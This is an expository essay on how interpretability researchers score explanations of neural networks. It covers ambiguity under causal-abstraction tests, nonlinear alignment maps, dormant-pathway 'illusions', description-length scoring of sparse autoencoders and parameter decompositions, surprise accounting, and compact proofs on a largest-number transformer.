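The circuit-first search listed every subnetwork linking the inputs to the output and kept those that still answered correctly with everything else removed. It then went through each of these perfect circuits layer by layer and assigned every neuron a logic gate that fitted its activations.

Their algorithm-first search started with a formula for XOR, such as "at least one input is true, and not both", and tried to map its intermediate steps to neurons. They kept the mappings with an IIA of 100%. If one perfect mapping covered only part of the activations that another covered, they counted only the larger one, which they called minimal.

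One XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer gave these results:

| What they counted | Test it passed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | Right answers with everything else removed | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | A logic gate that fits each neuron's activations | 535.8 per circuit on average, 45,543 in all |
| Perfect minimal mappings | IIA of 100% | 159, for only two formulas |

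Only the 159 mappings passed swap tests. The circuits passed a form of zero ablation, and the interpretations only had to fit the activations that ordinary inputs produce.

### How different the explanations are

An example makes the number of interpretations less surprising. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. The activation of one first-layer neuron falls as more inputs become true, and they had to choose a cut-off for treating that activation as "true" or "false". The neuron computes "not both" with a low cut-off and "neither" with a high one. It arguably holds a count of the true inputs, which can be interpreted in several ways because they allowed each variable only two values.

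Other differences are smaller still. Judging by the cut-offs, the 24 interpretations fall into six groups of four, and the four in each group assign the same value to every neuron on every input. They differ only on combinations of neuron values that never occur. For example, if one neuron holds "not both" and another holds "neither", the second can't be true while the first is false, so a later neuron that reads them could be copying the first or computing "or". An interchange intervention could create the missing combination and might separate these two interpretations, but the circuit-first search didn't use any.

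The algorithm-first results also contain duplicates. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 XOR formulas on the same network and found that 4 of them had perfect mappings, with 12 mappings in total. One formula combines "at least one" with "not both", and another uses the same neurons to combine "neither" with "both". These two formulas give the same explanation with true and false swapped. The other two formulas form a similar pair, so only six of the 12 mappings are distinct.

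Six explanations still remain, and some of the differences between them matter. For example, "at least one" passes at either of two neurons, so a perfect IIA doesn't show where the network computes it. The totals also omit explanations that spread one logic gate over several neurons, because the circuit-first search didn't include them.

A false explanation can easily pass on a task this small. Two true-or-false variables give only four possible inputs and 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so a wrong mapping has few chances to fail.

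### Wider layers, more tasks and an image network

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. This suggests that the ambiguity doesn't come only from the networks' tiny size, since it would then shrink as they grew. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers only had time to search circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

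These networks had a lot of spare capacity, which may be why they allowed so many explanations. Méloux and colleagues tested this by training networks of width three to compute up to six gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell as they added tasks, up to four, and then showed no significant change. A language model uses its components for a huge number of tasks, which is some reason to hope that its explanations are less ambiguous. However, the number of explanations per gate in these networks stayed well above one.

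Training longer, to a much lower error threshold, modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of mappings for each one. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST image dataset. It had 784 inputs, then two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons, and an output. They couldn't enumerate circuits in the whole network, so they cut it at the first three-neuron layer and searched only the part after the cut, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier part could continue into any of these, so the whole network would have at least as many.

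The 3,209 circuits probably include many near-duplicates, because adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. The minimality test from the study of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit would remove these.

All this is good evidence that a perfect score doesn't identify the true mechanism. The results don't show how often a criterion ranks a false explanation above the true one, because nobody knows which explanation is true in these networks. The same enumeration on a compiled network would be more informative, because researchers could remove the true explanation and its correct rewordings from the list, then count how many false ones still had perfect scores.

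### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues mapped variables to whole neurons, but many researchers allow more flexible mappings. In distributed alignment search, the method used on the binary-addition networks, an alignment map translates the activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates between two inputs, then applies the inverse map to turn the result back into activations. The alignment map is usually linear, in effect a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and there is some evidence that networks store certain information nonlinearly.

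In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without a limit on the map, almost any algorithm fits any network perfectly. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
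4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The fifth assumption requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. The second and third can fail in real networks, but Sutter and colleagues argue that both usually hold closely enough, and prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.

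The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Because the activations identify the input, they determine the value of any variable in the algorithm. The map puts this value in one coordinate and the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the inverse map has to turn the new combination of coordinates back into activations. By the third assumption, some activations lead the rest of the network to the answer the algorithm predicts, so the proof can define the inverse map to return those.

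For example, suppose we falsely claim that the largest-number network holds a knockout tournament. If the base input is 40, 12, 7, 23 and we replace the winner of the first pair, 40, with 18 from another sequence, the output should be 23 under this claim. A powerful enough map can recover all four numbers from the activations, compute that 23 beats 18, and return activations that make the network output 23. Every swap then agrees with the claim, even though only the map computes a tournament.

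A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They tried maps that left the neurons as they were, linear maps, and nonlinear maps built from an invertible neural network. In the first task, a network saw two pairs of items and had to decide whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For an algorithm that checks each pair separately, linear maps scored well in the early layers of a trained network but much worse in the third. From the linear results alone, a researcher might have concluded that the early layers held the two comparisons. The nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, and over 80% on a network with random weights.

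The second task was indirect object identification, on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then chooses one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size before any training. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because untrained models can't do the task. In the largest model, the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while the linear map's IIA rose roughly as the model learned.

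The nonlinear maps did not always succeed. On the first task, an algorithm that copies the first item before computing the answer stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear map's insufficient capacity, because the activations seem to contain the item.

### Restricting the maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. In the binary-addition controls, linear maps did no better than chance on an untrained network, which also supports the restriction. But a researcher who assumes linearity can't use the same test to check whether the network represents the variable linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the Pythia models' own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn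 part of the task themselves.

Another option is to report how complex a map has to be to reach a given score. Researchers who train probes face the same trade-off. They have proposed control tasks that measure how much a probe can memorise, and scores that penalise complexity, but they haven't agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues say they find it intuitive to trust the linear results on Pythia but can't justify this formally.

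Requiring the map to work on new kinds of input may be a more promising restriction. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. Its IIA was low, although maps had done well on new sentences that reused the training names. A test like this would have shown that the perfect score on an untrained model was misleading. It also takes little effort, so there is little reason to leave it out. But a map that passes could still be wrong, because a false map can generalise too, even when it is linear and has only one dimension.

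### Dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how this can happen. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x through three neurons:

```
h1 = x      h2 = 0      h3 = x
output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3
```

The third neuron carries the number. The first also contains the number but is disconnected, so this neuron has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

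Suppose someone claims that the network stores x along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. We can test this with a base of 1, whose hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and a source of 5, whose hidden values are (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's component along this direction with the source's gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as the claim predicts, because the swap used the information in the disconnected neuron to switch on the dormant one. The same happens for every pair of numbers, so this false location has an IIA of 100%.

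The same problem could arise in transformers because their MLPs have many disconnected directions. In a GPT-2 MLP, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encoded the order of the names in the indirect-object task, first in the layer 8 MLP and then in the residual stream just after it. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference was reversed on average.

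| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three main heads that copy the right name can't read it.)

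The MLP direction depended mostly on its disconnected part, but the residual stream direction did not. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the residual stream direction was faithful and the MLP direction was an "interpretability illusion". They tested both directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so the effect in the MLP wasn't limited to the training sentences. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

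In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as real features of how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary in directions that the next component ignores, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a good explanation must avoid those directions.

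They also argue that the check for illusions rejects good explanations. In the three-neuron network, even the direction of h3 has a disconnected part. They calculate that removing this part changes the output of the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the check would classify the true location as an illusion.

This calculation follows Wu and colleagues in using the shorter vector left after removing the disconnected part, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the discrepancy worse. But if we rescale the vector to length 1, the hidden values after the swap are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the true location passes. The false location also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both locations reduce to it. The check therefore can't distinguish the two locations here, whether or not we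 rescale.

Swapping whole neurons does separate them. Taking h1 and h2 from the source gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, while taking h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and changes the output to 5. The whole-MLP swap in GPT-2 is a similar test, and it counts against the claim that the MLP holds the order of the names.

This test assumes that neurons are the right units, which is debatable in the small network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if its hidden layer is rotated, the supposedly false direction takes over the role of h3, so it could be called an alternative description of the same computation. They answer that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as the MLP and the residual stream. This answer seems right for any explanation meant to identify *which component* holds a variable.

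The two sides also disagree about how strong the GPT-2 evidence is. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of about 4% as a failure to find anything, and say their own studies routinely give much higher values, such as 85% for a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca. They point out that a model could go from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence in the right name without changing its answer, which would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so a component that consistently removes half the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

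They largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The disputed location in GPT-2 therefore did not look important by IIA, although it did by the other measure. The clear failure of IIA is in the three-neuron network.

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger effect when they changed which fact GPT-2 XL recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. But they fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this tests only an empty algorithm, "return the source's answer", and that the directions probably wouldn't work for other facts. This criticism is fair for the fact-recall experiment, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names.

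### Do the ties need breaking?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, and is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. They read part of Wu and colleagues' reply as taking this view, since a direction that reliably changes the output is useful whatever it is called.

This is reasonable for someone who only wants to make the change they tested, but riskier for someone who wants to know where the network stores something. Makelov and colleagues use dormant pathways to explain an earlier finding that editing an MLP's weights can change a fact even when that MLP doesn't seem to store it. If they are right, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact is stored. Two explanations can also predict the same result for every tested swap but different results for an untested one, so a researcher who wants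 to predict that result has to choose between them.

Another suggestion is to prefer the sparsest explanation, which would rule out circuits that only add idle connections to smaller ones. But Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. In the network where "at least one" passes the tests at either of two neurons, for example, the two mappings are the same size. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different algorithm.

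Their more demanding proposal is that an explanation should account for the parts it leaves out. By that standard, an adequate explanation would have to include both of those neurons, so neither mapping would be complete. A mapping that includes only the first neuron implies that the second does nothing, but the second also passes the swap test, so changing it affects the output.

The same requirement would exclude the false location in the three-neuron network, since h3 affects the output. It would also raise a problem for Sutter and colleagues' construction, which stores information about earlier variables in coordinates that the algorithm doesn't use. Their theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary algorithm would still fit if it had to explain those coordinates too.

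However, researchers would have to agree on which interventions on the excluded parts count. If they allowed swaps along any direction, the mixture of h1 and h2 would also count against the true explanation, because both neurons are irrelevant under that explanation. If they allowed only swaps of whole neurons, the true explanation would pass, but they would again be assuming that neurons are the right units.

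## Scoring an explanation by how much it compresses

Explanations that tie on intervention tests often differ in length, so a researcher might simply prefer the shortest. But an explanation can also be short because it ignores most of what the network does. The minimum description length principle therefore charges for mistakes as well as length:

```
total cost = bits to state the explanation
           + bits to state what it gets wrong
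```

The second term is the length of the corrections needed to recover the data from the explanation. Under this principle, the best explanation has the lowest total length.

### A worked example

Suppose a network takes strings of 16 bits and outputs "yes" exactly when at least two of the first three bits are 1. We want to send its outputs on N random strings to someone who already has the strings. We write explanations in a language of 32 words, which include the 16 positions (b1 to b16), "and", "or" and "not". Each word takes 5 bits to send.

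- A lookup table explains nothing and lists every answer, at 1 bit each.
- A short rule, "b1", claims that the answer is the first bit. It costs 5 bits and is wrong on a quarter of strings. Stating where it is wrong takes about 0.81 bits per string, which is the entropy of an event with probability 1/4.
- An exact rule, "or and b1 b2 and b3 or b1 b2", has nine words. It costs 45 bits and needs no corrections.

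| Answers to send | Lookup table | Short rule | Exact rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 21 | 45 | Lookup table |
| 40 | 40 | 37 | 45 | Short rule |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 816 | 45 | Exact rule |

The short rule scores best from 27 to 49 answers, although it is false. With more answers, correcting its mistakes adds more length than the extra words in the exact rule.

The scores also depend on the encoding. If one of the unused words in the language meant "majority", the exact rule would shrink to "majority b1 b2 b3" and take 20 bits. It would then score best from 21 answers onwards, and the short rule would never score best.

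So far we have compressed only the network's answers. As with the knockout tournament, a wrong mechanism that gives the right answers would need no corrections, so to score mechanisms, a researcher has to compress something internal, such as the activations or weights.

### Compressing activations

*Interpretability as Compression* applies the principle to sparse autoencoders. The message contains the values of the active features for each token and a decoder, the dictionary that turns those values back into activations:

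```
DL           = bits(feature values) + bits(decoder)
best choice  = lowest DL among autoencoders with error below ε
per token:     DL ≲ L0 · (B + log2 D)
```

L0 is the average number of active features, D is the size of the dictionary, and B is the number of bits used for each value. Naming one active feature takes log2 D bits. The limit ε replaces the bits for corrections, so errors below ε add no bits.

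At 7 bits per value, encoding one layer of GPT-2 with an autoencoder that has 65 active features out of 25,000 takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly takes 5,376. This comparison overstates the autoencoder's advantage because the autoencoder recovers only 93% of the variance.

The paper also considers a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. It gives the description length as 13,993 bits, but this figure seems to come from multiplying two terms that the formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, so the ordinary autoencoder's description is still shorter, but by a much smaller margin.

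The per-token formula leaves out the decoder's length because it is counted only once and matters less as the data grows. At 7 bits per number, the ordinary decoder would take about 134 million bits, and the explanation would save that many after roughly 34,000 tokens. The decoder's length is also the best argument against memorising everything, because the extreme dictionary has more entries than the number of sequences anyone could ever observe, so it could never save as many bits as its decoder takes.

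Compression alone doesn't make something understandable. A zip file, for example, is compressed, but a person can't read it. The paper therefore also requires independent additivity, which means that a reader must be able to understand each feature separately, and that the explanation of several features together must be the sum of their separate explanations.

In a test on handwritten digits, the paper compared autoencoders that had the same reconstruction error. The one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser ones had features resembling whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments. Nobody knows the true features of these images, so the result shows only that the score agrees with the intuition that strokes are a sensible way to describe digits.

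### Short codes with the wrong features

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to keep few features active, but this is only a rough substitute for making the description short. *Interpretability as Compression* shows the difference with two features, A and B, that are each either present or absent. An autoencoder can learn these two, or it can learn three that are never active together: "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average.

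Suppose A and B are each present 10% of the time. If they are independent, the two-feature version takes 0.94 bits per token and the three-feature version takes 0.95, so choosing the shorter description gives the right answer, while choosing the sparser one doesn't. But if A and B appear together 8% of the time, the two-feature version still takes 0.94 bits and the three-feature version takes only 0.69. If a network stored A and B as two separate directions, the shorter description would then be the wrong one.

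This reversal happens because the calculation encodes each feature separately, so it doesn't use the correlation between A and B. Encoding A and B jointly would take 0.68 bits with either dictionary, and the two dictionaries would score the same.

Hierarchies create a similar problem. Every bird is an animal, so a sparse autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by learning "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which leaves it with an animal feature that doesn't activate on birds. Chanin and colleagues studied this failure, called feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption* (2024). A better code records whether there is an animal, and then records whether it is a bird only if there is one. *Interpretability as Compression* shows that this always takes fewer bits, even though it uses more active features. Minimizing description length therefore gives the more natural features here, provided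 that the code allows hierarchies.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, measured how well autoencoders recover known features on a larger scale. They generated artificial activations from 16,384 chosen directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features were correlated, and 10,880 belonged to hierarchies. They then trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 features each and scored them in three ways:

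- variance explained, which measures reconstruction
- the average cosine similarity between learned directions and the true directions matched to them
- F1, which measures how well each learned feature detects its closest true feature (1 is perfect)

The autoencoders that reconstructed activations best were not the best at recovering features. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but did poorly on the other two measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the activations using only the first part of their dictionary, recovered features best despite poor reconstruction. Even so, their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974, so the information was available.

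Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't calculate description lengths. Under the per-token formula, autoencoders with the same L0, dictionary size and precision have the same description length. If we also count the bits needed to correct reconstruction errors, Matching Pursuit should have the shortest description, even though its features are among the worst.

They also varied the number of dimensions, which changes how much the features overlap. More overlap made reconstruction harder for every type except Matching Pursuit, which reconstructed better while its features got worse, apparently because its flexible procedure can use accidental overlaps between directions. Stronger correlations between features also raised the variance explained and slightly lowered F1, much as we would expect from the example with A and B.

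One objection is that 4,096 learned features can't match 16,384 true ones, so some mixing is inevitable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that autoencoders for language models are also too narrow, and that a good method should still recover some features cleanly. A more basic limitation is that no network produced these activations, so the benchmark can show that a dictionary is wrong but can't test claims about what a network does with the features.

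*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to examine the benchmarks. It includes 35 trained autoencoders, three deliberately damaged ones, and an oracle built from true features. A benchmark that ranked a damaged autoencoder above the oracle would be faulty.

### Compressing weights

To describe the computation more directly, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split the weights into parts, each of which is a set of weights for the whole network. They want the parts to have three properties:

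- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights. (This is a different requirement from causal faithfulness.)
- Minimality: the network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each part uses little machinery, measured by the ranks of its matrices. A matrix of rank 1 reads one direction and writes one direction.

The last two come from a description length:

```
L_MDL(x) = sum over parts c active on x of
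           ( log2 C + α · sum over layers l of rank(P_c,l) )

L_total  = L_faithfulness + β · L_minimality + α · L_simplicity
```

C is the number of parts, P_c,l is what part c contributes to layer l, and α is the number of bits of precision for each rank. Each active part takes log2 C bits to name, plus α bits for every rank.

With 128 parts and α = 8, each rank-1 part takes 15 bits to describe, 7 of them for its name, so an input that needs two such parts takes 30 bits. Merging them into one rank-2 part reduces this to 23 bits, because only one name is needed. But an input that needs only one of them now takes 23 bits instead of 15. Merging therefore shortens the average description if more than 53% of the inputs that use either part use both. With α = 2, the threshold falls to 22%, so the number of mechanisms found with this score depends on a precision setting that the researcher chooses.

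Braun and colleagues also identify a way to get a low score with completely false parts. Someone could train a separate small network for each of the original network's tasks, then add one more part equal to the original weights minus the sum of the others. The parts would sum to the original weights, and each input would need only one part, but none of the parts would have to resemble anything the original network does.

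The compression score needs an intervention test to rule out this kind of explanation. Braun and colleagues require that the output stay the same after removing any combination of the inactive parts, wholly or partly. Restoring some of the false parts would change the output, because the leftover part would no longer cancel them.

Checking every combination is impossible. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters, keeps the k most important parts, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradients with random ablations. Their method (SPD) splits each matrix into rank-1 pieces and trains a small function to predict each piece's importance g, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1.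 Its objective is:

```
L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β1 · L_random + β2 · L_random-by-layer + β3 · L_importance
L_importance = sum over all pieces of |g|^p
```

The two random-ablation terms penalise changes in the output, one when every layer is ablated at once and the other when only one layer is ablated at a time. The last term pushes importance towards zero, so a piece has a high g only if the network needs it on that input.

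### Tests on toy networks

Both teams tested their methods on small trained networks. One network compresses sparse inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its supposed mechanisms are the columns of its weight matrix, one for each input feature, because the network uses a column only when that feature is present. Another network computes x + max(x, 0) for 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to contribute to several calculations.

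| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Right directions, lengths about 11% too small | Right directions, lengths within 1% |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Right directions, lengths about 6% too small | Right directions, lengths about 3% or less off |
| Same networks with an identity matrix in the middle | Failed | Recovered |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons, one layer | Mostly recovered, but some parts also carried a second function | Recovered |
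| Same task, neurons split over two layers | More parts with two functions | Recovered, with slightly inflated contributions |
| 102 functions on 51 neurons, three layers | Struggled | Recovered |

The identity matrix is a useful test because its output equals its input. A method that decomposes activations could keep splitting them into finer features. SPD correctly found only two pieces for the two-dimensional identity matrix, because extra pieces would no longer add up to the weights.

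APD needed extensive tuning. Choosing k requires knowing roughly how many mechanisms are active at once, which nobody would know for an ordinary network. For the smallest network, Braun and colleagues also had to change how APD calculated importance. For the 100 functions, they started with 130 parts because some stopped being used during training.

SPD needed less tuning but still depended on the weight β3. Several pieces responded to the same input if β3 was too low, and SPD broke up a matrix that it otherwise treated as a single mechanism if β3 was too high.

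The two methods disagree about that matrix, which carries the neurons' results to the output. APD split it into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD found 50 pieces that were nearly always active together and behaved as one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues believe SPD is right and APD used a poor value of k, but they say they were unsure of the true answer beforehand. They do have other evidence, since SPD reproduced the neurons' contributions more closely and the over-split version had higher reconstruction error. Still, a network can't be an independent test of a method if researchers ran that method to settle what the network's mechanism is.

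SPD's successes also came on slightly easier tests than it might appear. The method doesn't merge its pieces into larger mechanisms, so the researchers grouped them by hand, which they could do because they knew what to expect. A stronger test would use compiled networks, where the program fixes the grouping in advance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that in larger models, pieces from a later version of the method respond to more coherent categories of input than transcoder features do. This is encouraging, but there was no known mechanism to check those pieces against.

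### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, proposes a score for explanations of why a network has some property. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula:

```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation
               + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation
```

Both terms are measured in bits. The first counts the free choices in the explanation, meaning the things that had to "just work out" for no stated reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if everything unexplained were random.

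ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves are joined by a final OR gate, and it outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR of two random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise of each output falls to about 0.415 bits.

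| What the explanation has noticed | Explanation | Behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that the circuit's two halves always give opposite answers, so one of them must be TRUE. It is also the true explanation, because ARC built the circuit by generating one half at random and negating it to make the other.

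The score passes this small test on a known mechanism, but the explanations it rejects are incomplete, not false. A harder test would include a false explanation that also made the outputs unsurprising.

The score also undervalues the pattern of NOT gates in the third row. The pattern is real and essential to the full explanation, but noticing it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. If we had scored 250 inputs instead of 256, noticing it would have raised the total. Someone who built an explanation step by step and kept only the steps that lowered the total could then have discarded a true one.

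Surprise accounting differs from compressing the outputs. The shortest description of this circuit's outputs is "always TRUE", which doesn't describe its gates. ARC wants to know why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE, so the explanation has to refer to its structure.

Scoring by compression also allows a lookup table to be a good explanation, since a network that has memorised unrelated facts may have no shorter one. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This comparison is easy to make for a hand-built circuit, but much harder for a network trained on billions of examples.

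### The choice of language

The main objection to all these scores is that a description's length depends on the language chosen for it. In the worked example, adding one word to the language cut the exact rule from 45 bits to 20. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this dependence explicit by defining description length relative to a background theory. ARC's calculation also has a background assumption, that gates are random until someone notices a pattern.

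A standard reply comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Any general-purpose programming language can run a translator for any other, so changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. As the data grows, encoding an explanation's errors eventually takes more bits than this fixed difference.

This works against explanations that make errors, such as the short rule above. It doesn't help when two explanations both fit perfectly, because neither incurs a penalty for errors, however much data there is. The choice of language can then permanently determine which one scores better. Yet this is when researchers most need a tie-breaker, since their rival mechanisms often predict the same results.

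Another reply is to let the network supply the language. Parameter decomposition measures simplicity by the ranks of the network's own matrices, so a researcher can't shorten a favourite explanation by inventing a word for it. But rank depends on how the network is divided into layers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the same computation may get a higher rank when it is spread over several layers, and they would prefer a measure that ignored this. (Unexplained dimensionality counts free parameters instead of bits, but it too depends on how one writes the explanation.)

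A more practical answer is to use known mechanisms to check which languages give the true explanation the shortest description. In the parity experiments of Shaw and colleagues, for example, counting layers towards description length would have favoured the program that trained transformers resembled, whereas counting rules did not. One task can't establish that layers are the right thing to count, and a language chosen to fit known networks would need testing on others.

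## Scoring an explanation by what can be proved from it

A proof avoids some of the trouble with languages because others can check whether it is valid and what accuracy it guarantees, however the explanation behind it is worded. The compact-proofs method of Gross and colleagues scores an explanation on the guaranteed accuracy and the amount of computing needed to establish it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the method promising because it takes many of their explanatory virtues into account.

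### From an explanation to a guarantee

Gross and colleagues use an explanation to write a program C, which reads a network's weights and returns a number b. They also give a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy:

```
for every network M' of this design:   C(M') ≤ accuracy(M')
for the trained network M:             b = C(M)

tightness = b / accuracy(M)
cost      = number of operations needed to run C on M
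```

The argument covers every network of the same design, so a mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee. If someone writes C for networks that attend to larger numbers and runs it on one that attends to smaller numbers, C returns a low b, which is still true. (Strictly, the guarantee applies to exact arithmetic. Gross and colleagues leave the effect of rounding to later work.)

Neither score means much alone. An empty proof takes no compute, and brute force (running the network on every input) gives the exact accuracy, but neither requires any knowledge of how the network works. An explanation therefore has to be judged on proofs that fall between these two extremes.

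The accuracy that can be proved is lower than the network's actual accuracy mostly because of pessimal ablation, which gives the unexplained parts of a network whatever values would hurt performance most. Suppose the explained parts put the right answer 5 points ahead of its nearest rival. The input counts as correct if the unexplained parts can reduce this lead by at most 3 points, but it counts as wrong if they could reduce it by 6, even if the actual reduction is only 0.1.

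Pessimal and ordinary ablation can suggest very different things about the same component. In the largest-number networks, attention depends slightly on a number's position in the sequence. Setting this effect to zero left the average accuracy practically unchanged (0.9993 instead of 0.9992), so ordinary ablation suggests that one can ignore it. For a proof, one still has to find the most harm the effect could do.

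### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds. Each has one layer, one attention head and, by my count of its matrices, 8,320 weights. It takes four numbers from 0 to 63 as input and outputs its answer at the last position.

The input can affect the answer through how much attention each number gets, through what the head copies from the numbers it attends to, and through a direct path from the last number to the output. The first two account for nearly all of the effect. The attention scores depend almost entirely on a single direction, which represents the size of a number and is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The head's copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters only when all four numbers are that small, as they are in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

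The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs all 64<sup>4</sup> sequences.

The *cubic* proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, relies on the head's output being a weighted average. Take the sequence 40, 12, 7, 23, where the largest number is 40 and the last is 23. If the network is right when the two middle numbers are both 12, when they are both 7, and in a few similar cases, it must also be right when one is 12 and the other is 7. The proof therefore only has to check sequences containing the largest number, the last number and at most one other. That leaves about 87,000 triples instead of nearly 17 million sequences. For each triple, Gross and colleagues assume the least favourable order.

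The *sub-cubic* proofs also use the head's preference for larger numbers. Suppose the largest number is 40 and every other number is either 40 or at most 35. C assumes that the smaller numbers attract as much attention as any number up to 35 could, and push towards a wrong answer as hard as any number up to 35 could, even if no single number does both. If the network would still give the right answer under these assumptions, C counts all these sequences as correct without checking the smaller numbers one by one.

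Sequences that contain a number from 36 to 39 count as wrong, even if the network gets them right. If C required a gap of 5 for every sequence, it would count about 23% of them as wrong before checking any weights. The actual proofs vary the gap from case to case.

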